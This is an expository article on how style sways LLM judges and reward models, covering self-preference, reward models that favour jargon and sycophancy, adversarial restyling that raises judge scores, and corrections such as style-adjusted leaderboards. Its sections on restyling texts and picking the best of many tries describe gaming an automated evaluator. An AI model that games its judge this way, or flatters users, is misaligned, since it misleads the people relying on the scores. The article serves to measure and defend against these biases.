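A made-up example shows how much a cue like this can help a judge. Suppose 100 answers are right and 100 are wrong, and 80 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones are polished. A polished answer then has an 80/120 = 67% chance of being right, and an unpolished one has a 20/80 = 25% chance. A judge with nothing else to go on could accept every polished answer, reject the rest and be correct 70% of the time.

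Polish should matter less to a judge that has other evidence. Polish is twice as common among right answers as among wrong ones, so it doubles the odds that an answer is right. That raises a 50% chance to 67%, but if other evidence already puts the chance at 95%, polish raises it only to 97%.

### What people's ratings teach

Developers train reward models on pairs of answers, each pair labeled with the answer a person preferred. As *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, these labels don't record why an answer won. If people chose an answer for its facts and it also had bullet points, a model could learn to reward the bullet points.

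In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many of the best open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, people preferred it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested four reward models trained on Skywork data. They used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, with Reber and colleagues' double rewrite as a control. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The reward models chose answers with lists about as often as people did, so they seem to have learned a human preference. But they chose answers that were vague or used jargon much more often than people did, and their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half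 of those pairs.

The usual training method suggests how a slight imbalance in the data can become a strong preference. It assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r is the reward model's score. If jargon were the only difference between the answers, a 54.4% preference would correspond to a score gap of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. That is a small gap, but the answer with the higher score wins however small the gap is. Between two otherwise equal answers, the model would choose the one with jargon every time, while people would choose it only slightly more than half the time.

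Across the five features tested (length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery), the correlation with people's choices averaged −0.12, and the correlation with a reward model's choices averaged +0.36. On average, people slightly disliked these features, while the reward model favored them. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences, which understates the disagreement because it ignores the opposite signs.

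The strongest evidence that training data matter is that changing the data changes what the models prefer. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature lost, the average gap between how often the models and people chose such answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Changing the data can also overcorrect a preference. *One Bias After Another* notes that developers had curated the data for several newer reward models to remove the preference for long answers, and some of these models then preferred short wrong answers to long right ones.

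Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The judges chose the answer that agreed excessively with the user roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The Skywork analysis doesn't cover these judges' training data, so it can't show where they learned this preference.

Replacing human labels with a model's labels doesn't necessarily help. In *From Constitutions to Control*, a Gemma model chose between answers by following Claude's constitution, a document of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

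Detailed checklists can also favour longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study of training with checklists in which 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something. Longer answers met more of these criteria but did no better on the criteria that reward leaving something out.

### Familiar text and self-preference

An earlier section left open whether a judge's verdict depends on how predictable it finds a text. The standard measure of this is perplexity. If a model gives the successive words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

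perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every word in a text a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4 on it. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model, and models tend to have low perplexity on their own writing.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) suggests that judges favour their own answers because they favour predictable text in general. The researchers took pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and grouped them by how much the two answers differed in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Most of the open models they tested chose the more predictable answer more often than people did. For most of these judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own, which fits this explanation.

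Wataoka and colleagues couldn't get GPT-4's perplexities, so they couldn't test their explanation on the model that showed the strongest self-preference. The other judges were mostly from 2023 and included some Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

GPT-4's self-preference may also be smaller than it looks. When people preferred GPT-4's own answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The difference between these rates is its bias score, 0.52. However, people had preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. If 8% of the human votes were mistakes, GPT-4's answer would have been the better one in about 60% of the 278 pairs it lost, and GPT-4 would have been right to disagree with many of those votes.

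Later evidence suggests that perplexity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, on pairs with one answer in English and one in Chinese. The difference in perplexity had a correlation of −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference, so it accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge still leaned towards English when the difference in perplexity was the same. Cai and colleagues' vacuous explanations were highly predictable but unpersuasive, which also suggests that judges don't simply prefer predictable text.

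A judge might instead favour a text because it recognises the writing as its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that three models could pick out their own texts more often than chance. When further training made them better or worse at this, their self-preference rose or fell in proportion. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-preference in newer judges was related more to self-recognition and length than to perplexity.

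Pombal and colleagues tested 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on criteria that a program can check. For each judge, they calculated how often it wrongly marked a failed criterion as met when judging its own work. They then divided this by the judge's rate of the same error on unrelated models' work, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, where each criterion was whether the code would pass a particular test, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5.

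GPT-5's ratio is large partly because its denominator is small. GPT-5 judged 97% of these criteria correctly, so it rarely passed failing code it hadn't written. Differences in how hard the code was to judge also explain some of the effect. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code that was about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups and to zero in the easiest.

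The remaining self-preference may have little to do with style, since GPT-5 may make the same mistake about a problem when writing a program and when judging that program. Simpler criteria, such as whether an answer contains no commas, leave less room for such mistakes. On those criteria, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically clear self-preference, with ratios of 1.08 and 1.30.

### When a judge can't check

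A judge may have to grade a solution to a problem it can't solve. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that a model's performance on a task may affect how valid it is as a judge of that task. This may be because style counts most when a judge has no other evidence, as the polish example suggests. Consistent with this, Cai and colleagues found that persuasive explanations had about half as much effect on easy questions as on the main set.

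But style doesn't explain every error by a judge that can't check an answer. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 real students' maths solutions that a judge had marked at least 2 points off, and rewrote them in a standard format without changing their logic. The judge was still at least 2 points off on 88.9% of them and gave exactly the right mark to only 2.8%. Even this modest improvement could be partly chance, because the study used only solutions the judge had already marked badly.

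The students' reasoning itself seems to have been unfamiliar. On a measure of how predictable each step was to another model, the students' mistaken steps scored 0.110, and LLMs' mistaken steps scored 0.327. Rewriting the students' steps in standard form lowered their score to 0.060, but it should have raised the score if the wording had been the problem.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that those better at spotting a clearly superior answer often favoured their own answers as much as weaker models did, or more. It measured this self-preference on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. The result suggests that being unable to check answers isn't the only reason judges rely on style. If it were, stronger models should show less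 bias.

This doesn't rule out the explanation, because checking can't settle a choice between two equally good answers. Style may decide fewer of a strong judge's verdicts overall, even if the judge has strong style preferences when answers are otherwise equal. The test also depends on the two scoring models, whose scores correlated at only 0.66.

### How a cue loses its value

A judge can rely on polish only while wrong answers are less likely to have it than right ones. Suppose a free tool now polishes any answer, so that all 100 right answers and all 100 wrong ones are polished. A polished answer then has only a 50% chance of being right. A judge that still accepted every polished answer would accept all 200, and its accuracy would fall from 70% to 50%.

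The loss is smaller if only some writers use the tool. If it polishes half of the unpolished right answers and half of the unpolished wrong ones, 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones are polished. A polished answer then has a 56% chance of being right, compared with 50% for all answers. But if all the writers of wrong answers use the tool and nobody else does, all the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones are polished. A polished answer then has only a 44% chance of being right, so polish is now evidence that an answer is wrong.

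Research papers seem to have gone through such a reversal. Among preprints that showed signs of LLM use, Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a lower chance of publication. Reviewers' scores at ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. The comparison doesn't prove that LLMs caused the reversal, since authors chose whether to use them and the detection method is imperfect. The data also end in June 2024, before today's much better writing tools.

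Cover letters offer a clearer before-and-after comparison. On 19 April 2023, the job site Freelancer.com gave some of its paying members a tool that writes an application tailored to the job in one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than 5 million applications from before and after the launch. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job post and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

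The correlation fell within the first month, and it fell more among employers who had recently hired for similar work. Employers also paid more attention to workers' reputation scores on the site, which are harder to fake, as the correlation between a worker's score and being contacted rose by 22%. An LLM judge can't learn from experience like this unless its developer retrains it or changes its instructions, so it may keep rewarding a cue that is no longer informative.

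According to Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin and Silbert found in a separate study of the same site that a well-tailored application no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. They also simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications, and there employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages after the real launch, though they caution that the long-term effect could differ.

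If judges stop trusting polish and go by status instead, they create another problem. Cui and colleagues warn that relying on reputation favours established workers over newcomers, and Kusumegi and colleagues expect reviewers to rely more on an author's institution. An LLM judge that did the same would become more sensitive to the labels discussed in the previous section.

### Small biases under selection

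A style effect that averages zero can still raise scores if someone can try many versions and keep the best. Suppose that restyling a text changes its score by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the changes are independent and follow a normal curve, the best of n versions gains on average

expected gain = σ × m(n)

where m(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal curve. For 25 draws, m is about 1.97. With σ = 0.5 points, the gains are:

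| Versions tried | Average gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.25 |

The best of 25 restyled versions scores about 1 point higher than the original, even though a single restyling is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. The gain would be smaller if the versions resembled one another or if the original already scored near the top of the scale.

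Some of this gain may be luck, because many judges score the same text differently each time. Suppose that real differences in style have a standard deviation of 0.3 and chance variation has a standard deviation of 0.4. The combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the best of 25 versions still appears to gain 0.98 points. But on average, only 0.3²/0.5² = 36% of that gain comes from style. If the judge scored the winning version again, the gain would shrink to about 0.35 points on average, but if the first score is final, the writer keeps the full 0.98.

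Competition makes small gains in score matter more. Suppose a conference accepts the top 5% of papers, and scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. Adding half a point to the score of a randomly chosen paper raises its chance of acceptance from 5% to nearly 13%.

Training applies this kind of selection repeatedly, even if no one intends to exploit the judge. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that training on human preferences greatly amplifies a slight length imbalance already in the data.

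### Restyling on purpose

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, ICML, 2026) tested what happens when someone adapts a text's style to a particular judge. The judges were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, o3-mini and Qwen3-235B, all of which now have successors. More than 65% of attempts succeeded, and scores rose by 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale.

"Success" in that figure means any increase in score. Each text got up to 25 tries, so some increase was quite likely by chance. If a judge's scores for an unchanged text varied randomly and never tied, at least one of 25 further scores would be higher than the first in 25 of 26 cases (96%). Real judges often repeat the same whole number, so the probability of a chance increase would be lower, but the size of the gains is still better evidence than the success rate.

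The gains varied widely between judges in a test based on paper reviewing:

| Judge | Original score | Random restyling | Adaptive restyling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.90 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

The average score DeepSeek-R1 gave rose by almost 2 points, enough to make a middling paper rate as strong, while o3-mini's rose by 0.24. *Turning Bias into Bugs* presents this in its main text as a test on papers, but an appendix describes the restyled texts as reviews of papers, so it is uncertain how much an author could gain by restyling a submission.

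Random restyling achieved 84% to 92% of the gain from adaptive restyling with every judge except o3-mini, where it achieved 42%. Most of the danger therefore comes from being able to try many versions and see their scores, which requires no understanding of the judge.

Chance could account for part of both gains. DeepSeek-R1's original scores had a standard deviation of 0.97. If its scores for the same text varied that much, picking the best of 25 would add about 1.9 points without any restyling. The spread may instead reflect differences between texts. There is also some evidence that style mattered, because general rewriting with the same number of tries raised DeepSeek-R1's score only to 6.84, compared with 7.31 for random restyling. Scoring each unchanged text 25 times would have measured the effect of chance directly.

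Texts that scored well with one judge often did not score well with another. Yang, Hooi and colleagues attribute this to each judge having its own stylistic preferences, and the differences between judges described in earlier sections support that explanation. But luck would produce the same result, because a text that scored well with one judge by luck would have no advantage with the next.

Adaptive restyling raised scores more for factual questions than for more subjective ones. On one set of chatbot questions, the gains were 2.85 and 1.85 points respectively, and a second set showed a similar difference. Persuasion research would predict the opposite, since facts should be easier to check. The answers to factual questions may have started with lower scores and so had more room to rise. The judge may also be unable to answer a question even when it has a definite answer.

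The restyling may also have changed what some texts claimed. Yang, Hooi and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how well each kind of edit preserved meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Most kinds averaged above 0.9, but one averaged 0.72. The researchers also used an automatic measure of how similar the texts were, but it can miss a small change that alters a claim. Without human checks like those of Ji and colleagues, we can't tell how much of the gain came from style alone.

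## Correcting for style without changing the judge

Most people who use an LLM judge can't retrain it, but they control its prompt, the texts it receives and how they combine its verdicts. They can warn the judge about style, rewrite every text in the same plain form, estimate the effect of style and subtract it afterwards, or give the judge a description of each text's style. A good correction lowers Δ, the effect of style, without lowering Γ, the effect of substance.

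### Warnings and structured prompts

The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. Hwang and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution, then repeated their test of persuasive sentences on one maths benchmark. The warning weakened some appeals, including appeals to consistency and pity, but not appeals to identity or reciprocity. Asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to make the appeals more effective, because the judge often used the persuasive sentence in its justification.

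This is weak evidence against warnings. Without a warning, each appeal raised this judge's average score on that benchmark by less than 2%, so there was little effect to remove. The warning seemed to work against some appeals and not others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Yin and colleagues tested warnings on newer judges and larger effects. They added a cue such as an invented citation or professional formatting to the wrong answer in each pair and left the right answer plain. The warning named the cue used in that pair. In a separate condition, the judge reviewed its own verdict for signs of bias toward the cue, then decided again. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer across 500 pairs per cue.

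| Cue on the wrong answer | Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Invented citations | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Invented citations | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Professional formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Professional formatting | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
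| Professional formatting | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

Warning the judges about citations helped a great deal. When warned about formatting, all three judges did slightly worse, by two to four answers in 500, which could be chance. Self-review helped more consistently, with gains in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias that Yin and colleagues tried. For citations, however, it was less effective than a warning, correcting 28 of Claude's 106 mistakes compared with 62. In its reviews, Claude typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

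These gains may overstate how much the judges improved, because the cue was always on the wrong answer. A judge that always chose the answer without citations would get every pair right, so a warning could raise accuracy just by making the judge avoid answers with citations. Operators also have to know what to warn about. When the self-review mentioned only "any systematic bias", Claude's accuracy with citations rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%.

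A structured prompt gives the judge steps for reaching a verdict, rather than a list of things to ignore. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik combined three common techniques. The judge scored both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, explained its analysis step by step, and then repeated the process with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie. The table compares this combination with a minimal prompt. LLMBar is a test set in which one answer is clearly better and the other only looks appealing. The last column shows the bias score from the padded answers described earlier.

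| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Correct on LLMBar | Bias towards longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% | −0.12 → 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% | 0.24 → 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% | 0.44 → 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% | −0.04 → 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% | 0.40 → 0.32 |

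Agreement with people rose by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both gains remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. But Claude's bias towards markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.74. Four of the five judges also became more favourable to padding.

A judge's agreement with people can rise without any change in its style bias. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 4% ties before the combined method and 16% with it. Just swapping the order of the answers accounts for 4.7 of the 7.5 points the judge gained in agreement. Human voters also respond to length and formatting, so a judge can agree with them more while keeping the same preferences. On LLMBar a tie is always wrong, which is why swapping the order lowered accuracy there for all five judges.

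Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced style bias more. It lowered the markdown bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though even 0.49 is large. It also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. This seems to conflict with the result from Hwang and colleagues, but a persuasive sentence, unlike a bullet point, gives the judge a claim to repeat in its reasoning.

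### Rewriting every answer in one form

Differences in style can't sway the judge if every answer is in the same style. Soumik recommends putting all answers into one format before judging, but didn't test this. The simplest way is a script that deletes markdown symbols. It doesn't change the words, so their tone and any appeals to authority remain, and it can make a table unreadable. A language model can rewrite the whole text in plain prose, which removes more of the style but may also change the substance.

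Controlled tests give this approach limited support. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested whether rewriting answers in a new style weakens a judge's preference for its own answers. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them, this self-preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Larger models in both families started with much less self-preference, and it fell for them too. However, the new style was "attractive" for the Llama models and "humorous" for the Qwen models. The benefit may therefore have come from disguising who wrote the answers, and it is unclear whether plain prose would do that as well.

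Rewriting a text helps only if its style caused the judge's errors. In *RealMath-Eval*, the judge still misjudged nearly nine in ten of the students' solutions after they were rewritten into standard form, as the previous section described.

A rewriter can also correct errors in an answer. Suppose a student solves 3x + 6 = 18 by writing "3x = 12, so x = 3". A model told only to tidy the wording might change the 3 to a 4, and the judge would then be grading the model's answer instead of the student's. GPT-4o made a smaller repair when it corrected the typos in the film reviews described earlier. Weak answers have more errors to fix than strong ones, so repairs shrink the difference in quality that the judge is supposed to measure.

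The rewriter can just as easily damage the text, by dropping a condition that reads like padding or turning "may improve" into "improves". Human reviewers in the study by Ji and colleagues compared 40 research ideas with versions stripped of rhetoric. They judged the substance intact in 95% of them and the scientific quality the same in 92.5%. If a 5% error rate is typical, rewriting 600 ideas would change the substance of about 30, though a sample of 40 gives only a rough estimate. One precaution is to score both the original and the rewrite, then have a person read the texts whose scores differ most.

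### Subtracting style from the results

Style adjustment leaves the texts and the judge alone and corrects the ratings calculated from the verdicts. It starts from the formula for preferences in the previous section, known as the Bradley–Terry model, and adds a term for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·(s_A − s_B))

Here β is a competitor's quality, s measures a style feature such as length, and γ is the weight of that feature in the verdicts. The total in the brackets is the log-odds of a win, and the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns it into a probability. A program finds the values of β and γ that best fit all the recorded verdicts, and the adjusted ranking uses β alone.

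Suppose model A beats model B with log-odds of 0.6, or a 65% chance of winning. If the style term contributes 0.4 of that, 0.2 is left for quality. With style equal, A's chance of winning would be 55%.

The program can separate β from γ only if models vary their style from question to question. If A always wrote 500 words and B always wrote 100, we couldn't tell from their contests whether A won because its answers were better or because they were longer. The estimate has to come from questions on which models wrote more or less than they usually do.

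Dubois and colleagues' *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the method on a leaderboard run by an LLM judge, using regression to remove the effect of length from the judge's verdicts. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) then applied the idea to Chatbot Arena. The Arena's rankings and most of the evidence below come from human votes, which show how well the method works but not how strongly LLM judges respond to style.

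LMSYS adjusted for length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers' counts by the sum of those counts. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. AlpacaEval instead divides the difference by its standard deviation, then applies the tanh function, which levels off so that an enormous difference counts for little more than a large one.

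Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. An answer one standard deviation longer on this scale had e^0.249 = 1.28 times the odds of winning. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

Style adjustment is now standard on several leaderboards. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has been the default view on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, since May 2025. Compar:IA, the French government's leaderboard, also turns it on by default. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

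Huang and colleagues used the method in October 2026 to compare language models that AI agents had trained. Before adjustment, NVIDIA's own model scored 1,182 points and the best agent-trained model scored 1,161, a gap that corresponds to NVIDIA's model winning about 53% of the time. After adjustment, their scores were nearly equal, at 1,095 and 1,094. The coefficients differed from those of 2024 and between the study's two rounds of voting. Bold type had a coefficient of 0.223 in the first round and −0.007 in the second, though the estimates are rough because each round had only about a thousand votes. Coefficients from one leaderboard therefore shouldn't be reused on another without checking.

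Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a similar problem. In August 2025, the site stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. The same type of formula can correct for things other than style. In May 2026, Arena added terms to correct for voters' preference for the answer on the left and for the advantage of models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

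### What the adjustment misses and what it takes away

The formula can subtract only the features that someone has measured. In the example, suppose A is also more cheerful than B, and that cheerfulness accounts for 0.1 of the 0.2 left over. If nobody measures tone, this 0.1 stays in A's quality rating. Subtracting it would lower A's chance of winning from 55% to 52.5%. Arena's first adjustment didn't account for tone. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added an adjustment for sentiment, noting in the LMArena blog post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive. The coefficients also describe average preferences, so they offer little protection against a writer who searches for what one particular judge rewards.

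The opposite error is to subtract real quality. As LMSYS points out, an answer to a reasoning question may be both longer and better because it explains its steps, but the formula attributes its win to length. If 0.3 of the 0.4 in the example came from useful content, A's true advantage is 0.5, which gives it a 62% chance of winning, and the adjustment wrongly reduces that chance to 55%.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the largest test of this trade-off, using about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type had 19.0% higher odds of winning when the analysis adjusted only for formatting, and 11.0% higher odds when it also adjusted for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The analysis divides the credit for a win among features that usually appear together, so the figure for each one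 depends on which others are included.

An individual model's rank depends heavily on which features the correction includes. With all of them included, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. The largest moves were gpt-oss-120b's fall of 48 places and GPT-5.3's rise of 43. Compar:IA's live leaderboard adjusts only for length and formatting. In July 2026, turning that adjustment on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

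Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with tests that don't depend on votes, because those changes may look like improvements to anyone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is the better model. On the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the unadjusted ranking correlated at 0.717 with the scores of 38 models. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.635. The formatting adjustment gave a lower correlation on all seven benchmarks, but none of these differences was statistically clear. The comparison also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the models that had moved most. It therefore provides no evidence that adjustment makes the ranking a better measure of capability.

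Varied vocabulary was one of the strongest predictors of a win. An answer with one standard deviation more variety had 16.8% higher odds of winning. The variety might be mere polish, or it might come from dealing with the topic more specifically. Subtracting its effect would be right only if it were polish, and the votes don't show which it is.

The formula also uses the same γ for every question, although a feature's effect can vary. An increase in length of one standard deviation was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among short answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among long ones. An adjustment based on the average effect would therefore subtract too little from a model that expands very short answers.

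This may have happened in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. After receiving users' votes, one agent retrained its model, and the model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Even with scores adjusted for style, its gap to NVIDIA's model narrowed from 207 points to 35. An answer of 61 tokens is often too short to be useful, so much of this gain may be real, but some could be an effect of length that the formula did not remove.

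Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. If a model has the same rank in both, the measured features don't explain its rank. If its rank changes sharply, only an experiment with matched pairs can show which ranking is closer to the truth.

### Telling the judge what style it is reading

Ji and colleagues tried a more specific warning. Their SciStyleExtractor is a small model that generates a note on a research idea's style before the judge evaluates the idea. The note names the type of style, estimates how far the text departs from neutral prose, and lists what the judge should discount. For a wordy proposal, the note might be that the extra length is stylistic and deserves no credit. The judge receives the original idea with the note, so nobody has to rewrite the idea or retrain the judge.

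The extractor learns by comparing two judges. A "teacher" judge receives an ideal note about the style, and a "student" judge receives the extractor's note. Training changes the extractor to reduce the difference between their outputs, measured by

KL = Σ P_T(y) ln[P_T(y) / P_S(y)]

where P_T(y) and P_S(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to output y. If the teacher gives a score of 6 an 80% chance and a 7 a 20% chance, while the student gives each 50%, the difference is 0.19. It is zero when they agree exactly. This step adds little to simpler training on example notes, which lowered the Style Bias Index (SBI) of the Qwen3.5-4B judge from 0.639 to 0.406. With both kinds of training, it fell to 0.380.

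On average across four general-purpose judges and three amounts of background literature, the extractor lowered SBI from 0.566 to 0.501. It raised the Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) from 0.504 to 0.759 and the Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) from 0.554 to 0.899. Results differed greatly between judges. The table gives each judge's average over the three amounts of literature, without and with the extractor.

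| Judge | SBI (lower is better) | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |

The two larger judges became more sensitive to style. Their SBI was initially low partly because they often failed to separate good ideas from bad ones. It may have risen because they started to use more of the scale. All four judges got better at recognising substance, which matters more for choosing ideas, but Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest judge, accounts for about 60% of the rise in the average AWR.

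Prompting the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring did much less on average, with an SBI of 0.581, an SRR of 0.551 and an AWR of 0.571. The effect again depended on the judge. The prompt raised the SRR of Qwen3.5-27B from 0.46 to 0.73 but lowered that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.62 to 0.55.

Replacing the trained extractor with a strong general-purpose model made the judges overcorrect. Average AWR rose to 0.853, but SBI also rose, to 0.999. In the pairs used for AWR, the weak idea always has the persuasive style, so a judge can score well by marking down anything that sounds persuasive. With the general-purpose model's notes, Qwen3.5-4B reached an AWR of 1.00 while its SRR fell from 0.80 to 0.50. Some of the trained extractor's gain in AWR could have the same cause, though its higher SRR suggests this isn't the whole explanation.

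The extractor's performance on other kinds of text is uncertain. All the results come from texts that DeepSeek-V3 restyled, so the extractor may have learned only that model's style. Yin and colleagues found this kind of weakness in another model trained to help judges, which checks their reasoning for bias. On three kinds of bias absent from its training data, it lowered the judges' accuracy in five of nine cases.

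## Making the judge check substance

The corrections described so far give the judge no new information about the right answer. A judge that can compare an answer with a solution, a source or the output of a program has less need to rely on style. Developers can supply such evidence when the judge evaluates an answer, or train the judge beforehand to respond to substance.

### Reference answers

Comparing a final answer with a reference answer shows whether it is right, as long as the question has one right answer and somebody knows it. Most school maths and many factual questions meet this condition. The comparison can't show whether an explanation is clear or whether medical advice leaves out a warning, and it doesn't work for poems because they have no single correct version.

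Even on suitable questions, the judge has to decide whether an answer matches the reference. One question in EMBER, the benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, is when jelly beans became associated with Easter. The reference answer is the 1930s, and the human label for "the early 20th century" is "correct". The judge has to decide how vague an answer can be, and a phrase such as "I'm not sure" may make it stricter. This could be why hedges led some judges to reject right answers in EMBER even when they had the reference, while GPT-4o-mini almost never made this mistake on the easier PolyJudge-Uncertain.

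Splitting the job between two models would keep most of a response's wording from the judge. The first model copies out the final answer, such as "53", and the judge compares only that with the reference answer. The first model must also be able to mark a response as having no final answer, as with "maybe 51 or 53".

A reference can also be a complete solution, which shows the judge what an answer leaves out. Mittal and Arike had GPT-4.1 score the completeness of maths solutions from which they had deleted steps. GPT-4.1 gave lower scores on average when it could also see the original solution and the deleted steps. But a full solution can mislead a judge, because a valid method may look wrong if it differs from the one in the reference.

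### Solving the problem first

When nobody has a reference answer, the judge can write its own. This worked well for GPT-4 in the 2023 maths test described earlier, where it wrote its solutions before seeing the answers it had to judge.

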